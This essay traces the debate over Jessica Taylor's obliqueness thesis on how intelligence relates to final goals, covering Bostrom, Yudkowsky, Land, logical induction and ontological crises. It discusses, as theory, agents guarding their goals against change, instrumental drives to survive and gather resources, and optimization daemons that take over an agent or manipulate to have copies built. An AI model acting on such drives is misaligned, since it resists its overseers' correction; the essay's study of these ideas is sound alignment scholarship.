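# Jessica Taylor's Obliqueness Thesis and the Orthogonality of Intelligence and Values

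## The orthogonality thesis and Nick Land's opposing view before September 2024

The obliqueness thesis holds that growing intelligence tends to change an agent's final goals, the things it wants for their own sake, without leading all agents to the same goals. Jessica Taylor, a former research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI alignment, published it in the essay *The Obliqueness Thesis* on the discussion site LessWrong on 19 September 2024. Taylor disagrees with two older views. The orthogonality thesis, in its strong form, treats intelligence and final goals as basically independent, like the two axes of a graph. The philosopher Nick Land rejects this and describes a "diagonal" between intelligence and goals. Taylor restates Land's image as a definite claim called diagonality, which says that final goals tend to converge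 to a point as intelligence increases.

Much of the debate concerns an idealized reasoner, the Bayesian/VNM agent. Such an agent assigns consistent probabilities to the ways the world might be and updates them on evidence by Bayes' rule. It also assigns every outcome a number, called a utility, and takes the action with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. VNM stands for John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who proved that any agent whose preferences satisfy a few consistency conditions acts as if it were maximizing expected utility. An agent that violates the conditions is vulnerable to a "money pump", a series of bets or trades that each look good to the agent but together guarantee a loss. The conditions don't specify which outcomes an agent should value, so an agent that cares only about paperclips can satisfy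 them as well as a philanthropist can.

No physical agent meets this ideal in a complex environment, because the exact calculation takes far too much computing. People and machines always reason and choose with limited computation, which is called bounded rationality. Before an agent can want anything in the world, it also needs an ontology, the set of things and categories it uses to describe the world. Ontologies change. For example, physicists once thought heat was a fluid and now think it is the motion of molecules. After such a change, it may be unclear what a goal stated in the old terms refers to.

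### Bostrom's formulation

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the orthogonality thesis to counter the habit of attributing human motives to machines. Human minds are all similar compared with the range of possible minds. Hannah Arendt and Benny Hill seem very different, but Bostrom remarks that someone comparing their brains might not be able to tell whose was whose. A machine need not share any of the motives that evolution gave humans. Its only goal could be to count the grains of sand on Boracay or calculate the digits of pi, and Bostrom thinks such a machine would be easier to build than one with humanlike values.

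Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean, roughly, skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. Such skill can serve any end, so an agent of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal. Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that strongly wanted to be stupid and could modify itself might soon stop being intelligent.

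The narrow definition also protects the thesis from the familiar objection that a truly rational being would see that some goals are foolish or wrong. Bostrom borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday, a preference Parfit argued was irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be a superb planner. He argues similarly that even if objective moral facts exist and motivate anyone who fully grasps them, a machine could lack the faculty needed to grasp them and still be very powerful. This approach is reasonable for someone who wants to know what powerful systems might do, but it assumes that skill at planning can grow without limit while judgment about ends does not improve, which Land denies.

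In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom kept nearly the same wording, including the statement that intelligence and goals "could in principle" combine in almost any way. Taylor finds the main ambiguity here, because the statement may mean only that an agent exists mathematically for every pairing, while some pairings are much more natural and much more likely to occur. A footnote in the 2012 paper clarifies that Bostrom meant most combinations are logically possible, not that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence an arbitrary goal or one that respects humans. On that reading, the thesis implies that a superintelligence is not guaranteed to be benevolent, but it doesn't establish how likely benevolence is.

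Bostrom paired the orthogonality thesis with a second claim, instrumental convergence. Whatever an agent ultimately wants, it will usually get more of it by surviving, keeping its present final goals, becoming smarter, improving its technology and acquiring resources. Intelligent agents with very different final goals will therefore tend to pursue these same things as means. Stephen Omohundro, an AI researcher, had earlier described such tendencies as basic drives of advanced AI. But Bostrom thought the pressure toward better reasoning had limits. An agent that doesn't expect anyone to exploit its inconsistent beliefs through bets loses little by keeping some of them, and it saves effort.

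### Yudkowsky's weak and strong forms

Taylor prefers to argue with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, because he had already separated a weaker claim from a stronger one. His encyclopedia-style article *Orthogonality Thesis* begins with the claim that arbitrarily intelligent agents pursuing any kind of goal can exist. Taylor calls this weak orthogonality. Strong orthogonality adds that such an agent involves no difficulty or complication beyond that of pursuing the goal itself.

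The argument rests mostly on an example in which aliens credibly offer a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip that people make. People would have no special trouble working out how many paperclips a given policy would produce, or searching for a policy that produces a great many. They would also keep eating, because starving would cut production. If minds that want only the money can solve these problems, then a mind that wants paperclips for their own sake can solve them too. So such an agent is possible, which is the weak form of the thesis. The strong form is that the agent need not be twisted, inefficient or unable to reflect on itself.

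The qualification about difficulty excludes goals that nobody could pursue. Offering payment, for example, would not help anyone make the number of apples on a table both even and odd. Yudkowsky lets the qualification cover the difficulty of finding actions that achieve the goal, but not any special difficulty in continuing to want the goal or in designing a successor that will want it. Strong orthogonality would be false if an agent could want paperclips only through a defect of self-knowledge that kept it from noticing how pointless they were, and if that defect also limited its intelligence. Yudkowsky means the claim to be true in practice and not merely by definition, so critics can fairly challenge it.

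Taylor restates the strong form in terms of program length. Take the shortest code for an agent with a given level of intelligence and a given goal. If strong orthogonality holds, its length should be roughly

length(agent) ≈ length(intelligence) + length(goal) + a constant.

Under the usual assumption that shorter programs are likelier to occur, this implies that how well a goal fits with a particular kind of intelligence would not affect how likely the two are to occur together. Taylor's case against strong orthogonality is largely that fit does affect this likelihood. Taylor basically accepts the alien example but thinks it helps the other side.

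As Yudkowsky presents it, the orthogonality thesis claims that at least one suitable agent design exists for each goal, so it need not hold for every design. AIXI-tl, a computable version of a well-known mathematical model of an ideal agent, can pursue only goals that are functions of its own sensory input, such as a reward signal. Its designers could not easily give it the goal of creating large diamonds in the world, but this does not contradict the thesis, because a different design could have that goal. People also attribute to the thesis the claims that someone would want to build a paperclip maximizer and that all moralities are equally well founded, but Yudkowsky holds neither.

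Yudkowsky argues that the space of possible minds is large enough to make existence claims easy to satisfy. If it takes a million bits to specify a mind, "some mind has property P" has 2^1,000,000 chances to be true, though he concedes that the same reasoning would work for almost any property. More specific support comes from formulas for agents that provably optimize whatever goal one writes into them, but those agents need vastly more computing power than their environments contain. Yudkowsky knows of no reason why practical, bounded agents could maximize worthwhile happiness but not paperclips. This is a reasonable point, but it supports the claim about bounded agents, which Taylor attacks, only by the absence of a known obstacle.

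One objection is that an agent might start with a strange goal and then think its way out of it. Yudkowsky's answer is reflective stability. Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he can foresee that taking it would lead to more deaths, which he now thinks is bad. A paperclip maximizer would refuse to become benevolent for the same reason, since fewer paperclips would result. Bostrom calls this goal-content integrity and lists exceptions. For instance, an agent might change its final goals to win the trust of others, or to avoid storing a part of its goals that will almost never matter. In a footnote, Bostrom adds that an agent whose ontology changes might have to translate its old goals into the new terms, a problem on which Taylor later built an argument.

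### Land's will-to-think

Land wrote against orthogonality on the blog *Xenosystems*, mostly before Yudkowsky's article existed, and so argued there against Bostrom and some fellow bloggers. Malcolm Pollack's 2017 post *Of Machines and Monkeys* quotes the central passage of one of these pieces, "Against Orthogonality". Land holds that Omohundro's drives "exhaust the domain of real purposes", and argues that nature has only ever produced final values by letting instrumental ones grow out of proportion. Evolution gave people a taste for sugar and for company because these once helped their ancestors reproduce.

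Pollack grants that this may be right about origins, but calls the further claim that nobody could ever find a purpose outside nature a statement of faith. Pollack adds that if nature contains no higher purpose, people are free to choose any goals they like, and that freedom gives them no reason to choose the growth of intelligence. Land's account of origins has another weakness. An instrumental value that has outgrown its purpose has become a final value, and it can work against the end it used to serve, as it does when people use contraception. The history of values therefore shows, if anything, that a process that selects for one thing can produce minds that want another, not that only the drives are real.

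"Will-to-Think" is a better argument, and Taylor considers it probably Land's best on the subject. Land objects that the story of Gandhi's pill leaves out the real problem, because Gandhi knows beforehand what the pill will do to him. Land proposes a different pill that will vastly increase Gandhi's intelligence but may also lead him to revise his values, perhaps radically, in directions he cannot predict, because only someone who has taken the pill can think the revision through. Land calls the desire to take it the will-to-think. He sees only one alternative, which is to refuse the pill for fear of losing one's present values, and he thinks the choice depends on whether people trust anything more than intelligence to show them how to act well. Anyone who answers yes and gives reasons is already relying on thought to defend a limit on thought. Land also predicts that minds that hold back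 will lose to minds that do not, so refusal is unsustainable as well as incoherent.

These are separate claims, and the charge of incoherence is weaker than it looks. Gandhi can use his current intelligence to conclude that an unpredictable change is a bad gamble, just as a sober person can reason about whether to get drunk. Someone who relies on reason need not accept every process that is supposed to increase it. The competitive claim might still be true, but it is about who survives and has no bearing on whether the survivors will want the same things. It is also the part of Land's case that gained new defenders in 2026.

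Wei Dai, a computer scientist and long-standing contributor to LessWrong, raised a different objection in September 2024, in the comments on Taylor's discussion of Land. He argued that Gandhi had more options than taking or refusing the pill. Gandhi could look for other ways to become more intelligent and pick the one least likely to subvert his values. He could also work on metaethics first, to clarify what preserving one's values means, or try to understand which methods of thinking tend to reach correct philosophical conclusions. Taylor agreed that Land was overconfident and that the pill was unrealistic, but took from it the lesson that thinking hard about metaethics will, in practice, change your values. Wei Dai replied that this doesn't always happen, because some people think about metaethics, decide that there are no objective moral facts, and keep the values they had. He thought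 those people were overconfident too, and cited them only to show that nobody yet knows whether correct thinking must change a person's values.

Wei Dai's alternatives weaken Land's argument more than Taylor's. Each is a way of thinking further, so a person who prudently declined the pill might still end up with different values, but more slowly. How often that happens is a factual question, and each side in this exchange offered only examples.

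### The *Xenosystems* review and the origin of the name

The exchange took place under Taylor's long review of *Xenosystems*, a collection of Land's blog posts. Taylor had posted the review on LessWrong on 16 September 2024. Taylor accepts a good deal of Land's case as it applies to people. Taylor thinks it is a mistake to talk as if humans already had definite values about the actual universe and needed intelligence only to carry them out. A rabbit has no preference about how to arrange the stars into computers, because it cannot represent the question. Unreflective human wants are limited in the same way, and only thinking can extend them to such unfamiliar things.

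Taylor does not think that Land has refuted Yudkowsky. Land had also argued that a very advanced intelligence must act on itself, and so would examine its goals as well as its means. Land cited evolution as evidence, since it failed to make humans care about spreading their genes. Taylor finds this a weak argument against the possibility of a paperclip maximizer. Taylor sees no good reason to doubt that something close to a VNM agent with a fixed goal could exist, but is much less sure that anyone could build one or that one is likely to arise. Another commenter defended Land with a ranking of thermostat, mosquito, rat, chimpanzee and human, in which curiosity and the desire for complexity appear to grow with intelligence. But the animals in that ranking all came from the same evolutionary process, and Bostrom's original warning was against generalizing from such a sample.

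Taylor concludes in the review that orthogonality is a bad metaphor. Preferences come closer to the VNM ideal as agents become more intelligent, so intelligence and values are not independent axes. Taylor also rejects Land's diagonal, because even at the limit the VNM ideal does not determine an agent's utility function. Taylor suggests that the true relationship may be an angle between 0 and 90 degrees, but wonders whether this stretches the geometric metaphor too far.

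In the same comment section, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, an alignment researcher, complained that people held only two views, either that we must preserve our values exactly as they are, or that this is confused and we should do whatever increases intelligence. Benson-Tilsen thinks that having goals at all means letting them develop as one encounters new things. At each "ontic crisis", a change in an agent's ontology deep enough to make it unclear what its goals refer to, the agent has to make free choices, including choices about what to be.

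Taylor's example of such a choice was how to bet on matters that are very hard to test or deduce. The agent has to settle on a probability without much to guide it, and if it changes that probability too much, it exposes itself to a money pump. The probability looks like a value because the agent chooses it and then keeps it, but the choice is not truly independent of intelligence, since further thinking and learning tend to concentrate beliefs.

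Benson-Tilsen replied that "obliqueness thesis" seemed a reasonable slogan for this view, and regretted that theoretical discussion kept moving toward the two extremes. When their picture of the world changes, he argued, some people try to translate the new world back into the old one, while others give up and settle for whatever works, and both groups avoid working out what to become. Taylor liked the name and used it for the essay she published later that week, crediting Benson-Tilsen.

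## Taylor's thesis and the arguments from the theory of rational agents

In the essay, Taylor turned Benson-Tilsen's slogan into a definition with three claims. The first two are that strong orthogonality and diagonality are false. The third is that agents have "Oblique components that do not factorize neatly" and do not tend to split into a value part that is basically independent of intelligence and a belief part that converges to a point as intelligence grows.

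The third claim, about factorization, goes further than the other two. If some goals were much easier to combine with high intelligence than others, but every agent kept its goal forever and improved only its beliefs, strong orthogonality and diagonality would both be false, and every agent would still factorize. Most of Taylor's arguments are about factorization, because an agent with no separable value part has nothing that could stay fixed while the rest improves.

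None of the three claims contradicts Bostrom's thesis, if he meant only that nearly every pairing of intelligence and goal is possible. Taylor says that two of the arguments put weak orthogonality "in doubt", but they don't contradict it as defined. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly separates the claim of theoretical possibility, which Bostrom's original paper defended, from the claim Taylor disputes, that we should expect almost no relationship between intelligence and motivation. The post argues that people slide from the first claim to the second and so exaggerate the chance of hostile AI.

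### Code length and overlap

Taylor's code-length formula for strong orthogonality fails if the code for an agent's intelligence overlaps with the code for its goal. Taylor's example is a mind that works by building algebraic structures and finding analogies between them and the world. Values expressed in terms of such structures can reuse code the mind already has, so the whole agent takes less code than its intelligence and goal would separately. Under the usual assumption that shorter programs are more probable, each extra bit of code halves a program's probability. An overlap of 20 bits would therefore make a pairing about a million times more likely than the formula implies.

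But overlap makes some goals easier to give an agent without making any goal harder. If someone could write a general planner that accepts any goal as an input, giving an agent the goal of making paperclips would require only the planner and a description of that goal, and Yudkowsky's phrase "no extra difficulty" would hold. To avoid this conclusion, Taylor has to read strong orthogonality as a claim about what is likely or deny that realistic intelligence takes the form of such a planner, and does both. The reading is easy to grant, though it changes Yudkowsky's claim, but the denial needs the arguments below.

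Low intelligence also limits goals, since a simple mind may be unable to represent a complicated one. A commenter objected that people often want things they cannot achieve. Taylor answered that an animal whose brain is too simple for social life is unlikely to have a social animal's values, and that animals that can't do mathematics won't care about mathematical beauty the way mathematicians do. The commenter accepted this as a point about understanding a goal, as opposed to working out how to reach it. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis already made an exception for minds too simple to hold a goal, so this point does little to weaken it.

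### The argument from Bayes and VNM

Taylor thinks the VNM conditions count against orthogonality, though some people take them as support for it because they leave an agent's goal open. Real systems can't do the exact calculation, so they rely on approximations such as random sampling and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards). An argument that begins with a VNM agent therefore assumes extreme intelligence, and doesn't show what values are like in weaker agents.

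Taylor's own argument is that agents with little intelligence will have beliefs and values far from the Bayesian/VNM ideal, because they lack the computing power to get close to it. Very intelligent agents will come close, because otherwise others could money-pump them. Low intelligence fits awkwardly with coherent values, as does high intelligence with badly incoherent ones, so intelligence and values are not independent. Taylor adds that incoherent values may limit how intelligent an agent can be, which is the basis for the doubt about weak orthogonality.

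Becoming coherent can change what an agent values. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A trader can lead it around this cycle repeatedly, charging a cent for each swap. To avoid this, the agent has to give up at least one of the three preferences, but coherence does not determine which one. If it drops only the first, B ranks highest; if only the second, C does; and if only the third, A does. An agent that ranked outcomes solely by the number of paperclips would already be coherent, so it would not have to change its preferences.

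The argument therefore works for agents that start with inconsistent goals, as humans and other evolved animals surely do, but it doesn't show that a consistent goal would change. A defender of strong orthogonality can restrict the thesis to consistent goals and lose little that matters to the debate about paperclip maximizers. The pressure to become consistent also depends on someone exploiting the inconsistency, as Bostrom noticed in the case of beliefs.

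One commenter wondered why anyone would have taken the VNM theorem as support for orthogonality. The VNM conditions are a weak constraint, and an argument that rational agents must satisfy them does not show that nothing else constrains their values. This seems right, and it removes a common reason to believe in orthogonality, though it gives no reason to disbelieve it.

### Trading beliefs against values

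Taylor next argues that an agent's choices do not reveal where its beliefs stop and its values begin. Suppose an agent gives each possible world w a probability P(w). Its action a in world w leads to an outcome r(a,w), and U is the utility of that outcome. The agent picks the action that maximizes

Σ P(w) · U(r(a,w)).

Now take any property e that a world either has or lacks, and write [e(w)] for 1 if it has the property and 0 if it doesn't. Build a second agent that gives double weight to the worlds with the property but values outcomes in them half as much:

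P′(w) = P(w)(1 + [e(w)]) / Z, where Z = Σ P(w)(1 + [e(w)])

U′ = U / (1 + [e(w)])

When the second agent multiplies probability by utility, the factor 1 + [e(w)] cancels. Its expected utility for each action is therefore the first agent's divided by Z. Since Z is the same positive number for every action, both agents always make the same choice. Taylor writes U′ as a function of the outcome alone, which works only if the outcome includes whether e held. Otherwise one outcome could need two different utilities.

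For example, let rain and dry weather each have probability 0.5, and let e be rain. Then Z is 1.5.

| | Chance of rain | Umbrella: rain, dry | No umbrella: rain, dry | Expected utility: umbrella, none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 1/2 | 6, 4 | 0, 8 | 5, 4 |
| Second agent | 2/3 | 3, 4 | 0, 8 | 3.33, 2.67 |

Someone who sees an agent take an umbrella cannot tell whether it thinks rain is unlikely but cares a lot about staying dry, or thinks rain is more likely but cares less, since both lead to the same choice.

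*Probability is Real, and Value is Complex*, by the alignment researcher Abram Demski, presents a more general version of the idea, which Demski credits to Scott Garrabrant and an earlier observation by Vladimir Nesov. Demski draws each event as an arrow on a graph, with the event's probability as the horizontal coordinate and its probability times its expected utility as the vertical coordinate. The arrow's slope is therefore the event's expected utility. Rotating all the arrows together changes both the probabilities and the utilities but, within limits, preserves the order of preference.

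In Demski's example, a traveller at a fork doesn't know which of two equally likely worlds is real. In Left World, the left path leads to a golden city (+1) and the right path to bandits (−1). In Right World, the right path leads to a nice village (+0.5) and the left path to a swamp (−0.5). The traveller goes left because more is at stake in Left World. After a rotation of 30 degrees, the traveller still goes left, but the beliefs and values behind the choice are peculiar. Going left now counts as evidence of being in Right World, and the difference in value between the paths in Left World has grown from 2 to almost 4.

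Some readers doubted that this was more than a mathematical trick. Demski concedes that other foundations for decision theory, such as Leonard Savage's axioms, rule out the rotation, though he considers this a cheat. One commenter preferred the approach of the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who derives probabilities from consistency conditions on beliefs before introducing utility, which keeps the two separate. Another pointed to finance, where analysts price derivatives with "risk-neutral" probabilities. These give extra weight to bad outcomes and explain the same behaviour that ordinary probabilities explain when combined with a dislike of risk.

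Taylor infers that since strong orthogonality is implausible for beliefs, it is, by this duality, implausible for values too. But the ambiguity doesn't show that any value changes. Suppose both agents in the table hear a forecast that is three times as likely before rain as before a dry day. The first agent's probability of rain rises to 3/4 and the second's to 6/7. For the first agent, the expected utility is now 5.5 with the umbrella and 2 without it. For the second, it is about 3.14 with the umbrella and 1.14 without it. The agents still agree, and neither has changed its utility function. An observer may be unable to tell which function is the real one, but under either description the values stay fixed while the agent learns.

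Taylor ranks this argument below the one from Bayes and VNM, and anticipates a similar objection: that values, together with whichever part of belief never changes on reflection, are orthogonal, and only the rest of belief changes. The natural candidate for the unchanging part is the prior, the probabilities an agent starts with before it sees any evidence. Taylor answers that realistic reasoners don't have a part like that.

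### Logical induction

The model behind this answer comes from *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), which Taylor co-wrote. It deals with uncertainty about mathematics, which standard probability theory doesn't allow. For example, if the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, then 1 + 1 = 2 logically implies that it is, so the laws of probability require a perfect Bayesian to be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. Anyone with limited computing time needs some other probability to use until they have worked the digit out.

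Garrabrant and colleagues get these probabilities from an imaginary stock market. Each mathematical sentence has a share that pays a dollar if the sentence is true, and the share's price is the reasoner's probability for the sentence. The traders are computer programs that read the prices and place orders, while a theorem prover slowly adds to a list of proved sentences. The prices pass the test if no trader with a moderate running time can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. For example, if "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents, a trader could buy a share every day and, once the proof arrived, gain 50 cents a day forever. The algorithm gradually adds traders and each day searches for prices at which their combined strategy makes no trades.

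Several results follow from this test. Every price eventually settles, because if one kept swinging, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. In the limit, the prices are consistent with one another. The prices also reflect patterns long before proofs arrive. If the far digits of pi are hard to predict, the reasoner learns to assign about a 10 percent chance to each one being a 7.

Taylor first uses the model against diagonality. By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, any consistent theory with enough arithmetic contains undecidable statements, which it can neither prove nor refute. Taylor says that beliefs about these can take "any probability in the limit". Garrabrant and colleagues prove a slightly narrower claim, that the final probability of an undecidable statement lies strictly between 0 and 1, with a minimum distance from both that depends on how simple the statement is to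 describe. The probability must also fit with those of related statements. These constraints still leave plenty of room for two good reasoners to disagree, even if they think forever.

However, these probabilities still change as an agent reasons, so they aren't orthogonal either. An agent usually can't tell in advance which statements are undecidable, so it can't set them aside as matters of taste. Reasoning also changes the probabilities of the undecidable statements themselves. Garrabrant and colleagues give an example in which a theory can't prove either of two sentences but can prove that at least one is true. Suppose a share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true, and shares in the two sentences sell for 20 and 30 cents. A trader who buys ten shares of each pays $5, and once the proof arrives, the shares are worth at least $10. To prevent this, the two prices must rise until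 they add up to at least a dollar. They could settle at 40 and 60 cents, or at 90 and 10. The argument requires the probabilities to change but doesn't determine where they should end up, which is a small, exact example of what Taylor means by oblique.

To connect this with values, Taylor imagines adding symbols for utility to the theory. The market would then make judgments about the utility of different outcomes more consistent and plausible over time, which would change what the agent takes the symbols to mean. Even if someone found a separate, unchanging value part, Taylor thinks the belief part would still contain these unsettled probabilities, and people who wanted an AI to share their judgments would have to match those too.

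A defender of factorization could reply that, for any particular algorithm and theorem prover, the final prices are a fixed set of numbers, which can be called the agent's permanent values, with everything before them treated as an estimate. This is true but of little practical use. No general method can calculate how long the prices take to get close to their limits, so nobody could find the final numbers this way and install them at the start. Taylor also reports that MIRI researchers tried for some time to reinterpret logical induction as Bayesian updating from a fixed prior, and failed. Success would have made it more plausible that a designer could specify a separate, unchanging part ahead of time.

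The bigger weakness is that a logical inductor isn't an agent. Garrabrant and colleagues call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", and note that it makes no decisions, not even about what to think about next. Taylor added the utility symbols, and no theorem covers them. If a designer instead defined the goal by a calculation that always finishes, such as counting the paperclips in a fully specified simulation, the market's estimates would converge on the right count and the goal would not drift. The model supports Taylor where a goal depends on questions that reasoning cannot settle.

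A commenter argued that Yudkowsky's definition already covers such questions. If the best way to pursue a goal depends on an undecidable statement, the goal inherits the undecidability, and strong orthogonality sets aside difficulties that come from the computational tractability of the goal itself. The commenter added that evidence short of proof still counts. If someone showed that P versus NP (the question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve) was undecidable, people would mostly keep their present opinion and act on it.

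Taylor replied that the commenter seemed to think either diagonality or strong orthogonality must hold, when the essay denies both. The commenter admitted to having misread that part. But the reply doesn't address the point about tractability. That point is good when an agent is unsure which action will work, but weaker when it is unsure what its goal refers to, because Yudkowsky's exception covers the difficulty of finding good actions, not the difficulty of settling what the goal is.

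### Optimization daemons

Taylor also draws on the history of failed designs. An optimization daemon is a sub-process that arises inside a large search and pursues its own goals. Researchers worry that daemons could arise in Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that weighs every possible program. Some of those programs might contain intelligent beings who predict accurately to gain influence over whoever relies on the predictions. Similarly, a trader in a logical inductor might manipulate prices to get a copy of itself built in the real world. Taylor concludes that if designers give an AI a simple division into beliefs and values and then supply enough computing power, daemons with different values tend to break out. A workable division, if one exists, will probably look quite different.

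Taylor had looked at the problem years before in *Maximally efficient agents will probably have an anti-daemon immune system*. That post describes an agent as a tree, with a main goal at the top and layers of sub-agents with sub-goals below it. The goal can become corrupted at each level, so an efficient agent would use some of its resources for defence, as a whale does against cancer. Any other creature that lived the way whales do would need the same defences against cancer, whatever its values. By this reasoning, agents would need about the same resources to resist corruption whatever their goals, as strong orthogonality would predict.

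Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied that the thesis could fail if defence took more resources at every level of the tree, so that a fully protected agent fell further behind as it grew. Successful agents would then accept takeover by their own daemons to stay competitive, and would end up pursuing a "grand bargain" among whatever values efficient daemons happen to have. Christiano thought this was the most likely way for orthogonality to be false, though he doubted the burden would be large enough to be an unrecoverable problem. In an exchange on Arbital, the site that first hosted Yudkowsky's article, he called 99 percent confidence in orthogonality "way too high", even for a version that let the agent be only half as efficient as possible. He also thought that if orthogonality failed, it would more likely fail for human values than for paperclips. Yudkowsky answered that he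 had not given the figure lightly.

Others doubt that daemons are inevitable. A commenter on the earlier post suspected that a well-built mind wouldn't develop sophisticated ones, and observed that the brain's visual system never seems to attempt a takeover. Another commenter, on the 2024 essay, was confident that designers could build an effective immune system against daemons. On this view, an agent that still chose a vulnerable design would know that something close to its values would be pursued, so an observer should see little change. Taylor accepts that a theory of factorization that daemons could not break would count against obliqueness.

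No one has built the agents that either side describes. The scenarios involving Solomonoff induction and logical induction rely on algorithms that nobody could run at the necessary scale, and they show that particular designs look insecure. In a takeover, a daemon replaces the agent's original goal with its own, which is different from the agent coming to want something new through its own thinking. The argument gives a reason to doubt that a goal written into a powerful system will survive, which matters for prediction, but it gives less support to the idea that intelligence itself changes values.

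### Taylor's answer to Yudkowsky

Taylor would even strengthen Yudkowsky's example of aliens who pay for paperclips by moving the payment to the far future or another universe, so that the belief in payment works more like a final goal. But Taylor points out that the example depends on duality. Readers find it hard to imagine wanting paperclips for their own sake, so Yudkowsky asks them to imagine a strange belief instead of a strange value. Intelligence affects beliefs of that kind. Smarter people would revise their opinions about which aliens were honest and able to pay, and about how many paperclips a policy would produce, though they might not all agree. They would also eventually have to decide what counts as a paperclip.

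The observation about Yudkowsky's method is fair, but the revisions apply mostly to the substitute, a person who makes paperclips for money. That person would stop on learning that the aliens are frauds, whereas a mind that wants paperclips for their own sake has no such discovery to make. Taylor could answer with a more extreme form of duality, in which all agents maximize the same unknown quantity and differ only in their beliefs about what it depends on. A paperclip maximizer would then be an agent certain that this quantity is the number of paperclips. But Bayesian updating never changes a probability of 1, so that agent's goal would stay fixed as well. Taylor therefore has to assume that real agents are never so certain about what they want, which is plausible for humans but would need more support as a claim about every possible design.

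Taylor deals with Yudkowsky's other arguments briefly. The space of possible minds is large enough to include many agents with values unlike ours, but obliqueness also predicts this, and the size of the space bears more on what can exist than on what is likely. Instrumental convergence rebuts one kind of objection to orthogonality, but not the kind Taylor raises. Reflective stability, the tendency of agents to protect their present goals, has a counterpart in logical induction, since a reasoner that kept changing its mind about an undecidable statement would lose money to traders. But the same traders also profit from probabilities that are steady and inconsistent, as in the case of the 20-cent and 30-cent shares. The threat of a money pump can therefore give an agent a reason to keep its commitments, but it sometimes forces the agent to change them.

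## Taylor's arguments from changing concepts and human values, and the first replies

A logical inductor revises its probabilities but keeps the same language. Real thinkers also revise their concepts, and Taylor argues that this changes their goals.

### Goals stated in an outdated ontology

The most direct way to give an agent a goal is to list the kinds of things that exist (an ontology) and then assign utilities to the ways those things might be arranged. Taylor compares making the list to designing a database. As the agent becomes more intelligent, it adopts a more realistic ontology. The old utility function doesn't apply to the new ontology, so the agent has to translate it, and the result depends on which ontology the agent has adopted. Intelligence and goals are then correlated through the ontology. Taylor thinks this contradicts strong orthogonality, and possibly weak orthogonality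 too, if some goals make no sense in any realistic ontology.

Take an agent whose only goal is to keep as much caloric as possible in a tank. Caloric was the supposed fluid of heat. According to the theory, nobody could create or destroy it, so all of it arrived when it passed from a hot body to a cold one, whether by direct contact or through an engine. The closest modern quantities are energy and entropy (here, heat divided by the temperature at which it flows). Suppose 600 joules of heat leave a body at 600 kelvin for one at 300 kelvin.

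| | Leaves the hot body | Arrives by direct contact | Arrives through an ideal engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caloric, in the old theory | All of it | The same amount | The same amount |
| Energy | 600 J | 600 J | 300 J |
| Entropy | 1 J/K | 2 J/K | 1 J/K |

Energy behaves like caloric when the bodies touch, and entropy behaves like caloric in the ideal engine, but neither does so in both cases. The choice between them affects what the agent does. If the tank is insulated and holds gas in one half, letting the gas spread into the empty half raises its entropy without changing its energy, so only an agent that had settled on entropy would do this. Another agent might decide that caloric doesn't exist and that nothing is worth doing.

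Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, tried to automate the translation. De Blanc wrote the paper at MIRI, under the institute's earlier name. His models of the world have a finite number of hidden states, with probabilities for how each action changes the state and for what the agent observes in it. Given an old model and a new one, the method looks for a map φ that turns each new state s into a probability distribution over old states s′, and for a second map that goes back. The translated utility is

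U_new(s) = Σ φ(s′ | s) · U_old(s′).

If the maps are good, the agent can translate a new state into old terms, predict an action's effect with the old model and translate the result back, and the prediction should match what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction. De Blanc adds up the mismatches in both directions, for observations as well as actions, using a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. A program then searches for the maps with the smallest total.

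In the test, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it learns that the corridor has five cells. The best map from ten runs matches each end of the four-cell corridor with the same end of the five-cell one, so the agent still wants to stand at the right end, as most people would expect.

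This is an easy case, because the agent can see when it has reached an end. If it had wanted to stand in the third cell, the same map would give the new fourth cell a value of 1 and the new third cell a value of about 0.5. In the old corridor, the third cell from the left was also the second from the right. The old goal didn't specify which of these mattered, so the answer comes from the algorithm. De Blanc admits that the method is ad hoc, works for only one class of models and would take too much computing for large ones.

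Taylor finds solutions of this kind unsatisfying. Having looked at the problem for a while, she doubts that a satisfactory one exists, though she says she will change her mind if someone finds it. Wei Dai replied that the lack of a solution so far is very weak evidence that there is none. In *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012), he had hoped for a general algorithm that could move an agent from any ontology to any other, which might solve many ethical problems at once, but he had also taken seriously the possibility that no such algorithm exists. He imagined a robot that collects spare change until a prankster upgrades its model of the world to particle physics. Its utility function requires a list of household objects as input, so it crashes when it doesn't get one. Wei Dai wondered whether people could do much better.

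Taylor answers Wei Dai with an argument that doesn't depend on past failures. In the ideal case, the new ontology would agree with the old one and only add detail, a structure-preserving relation that mathematicians call a homomorphism. Historical changes in physics were not like this, so any translation has to warp something. Taylor compares translation to lining up your mental map of a house with the real house, when the real one has more rooms and connects them differently. An agent could choose a measure of the warping and minimize it, but Taylor thinks this choice is more like a preference than something rationality can settle.

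De Blanc's method illustrates Taylor's point. It gives every state equal weight, including states the agent will never visit, and a different weighting could produce a different map. The caloric example also supports Taylor, because no modern quantity has all the properties the old theory required. But both examples show only that translating a goal involves a choice. An agent that chose a measure arbitrarily would still have a definite goal and could pursue it as well as any other. The argument is good evidence that goals stated in outdated terms will shift, but weaker evidence that an intelligent agent would have special difficulty pursuing the resulting goals.

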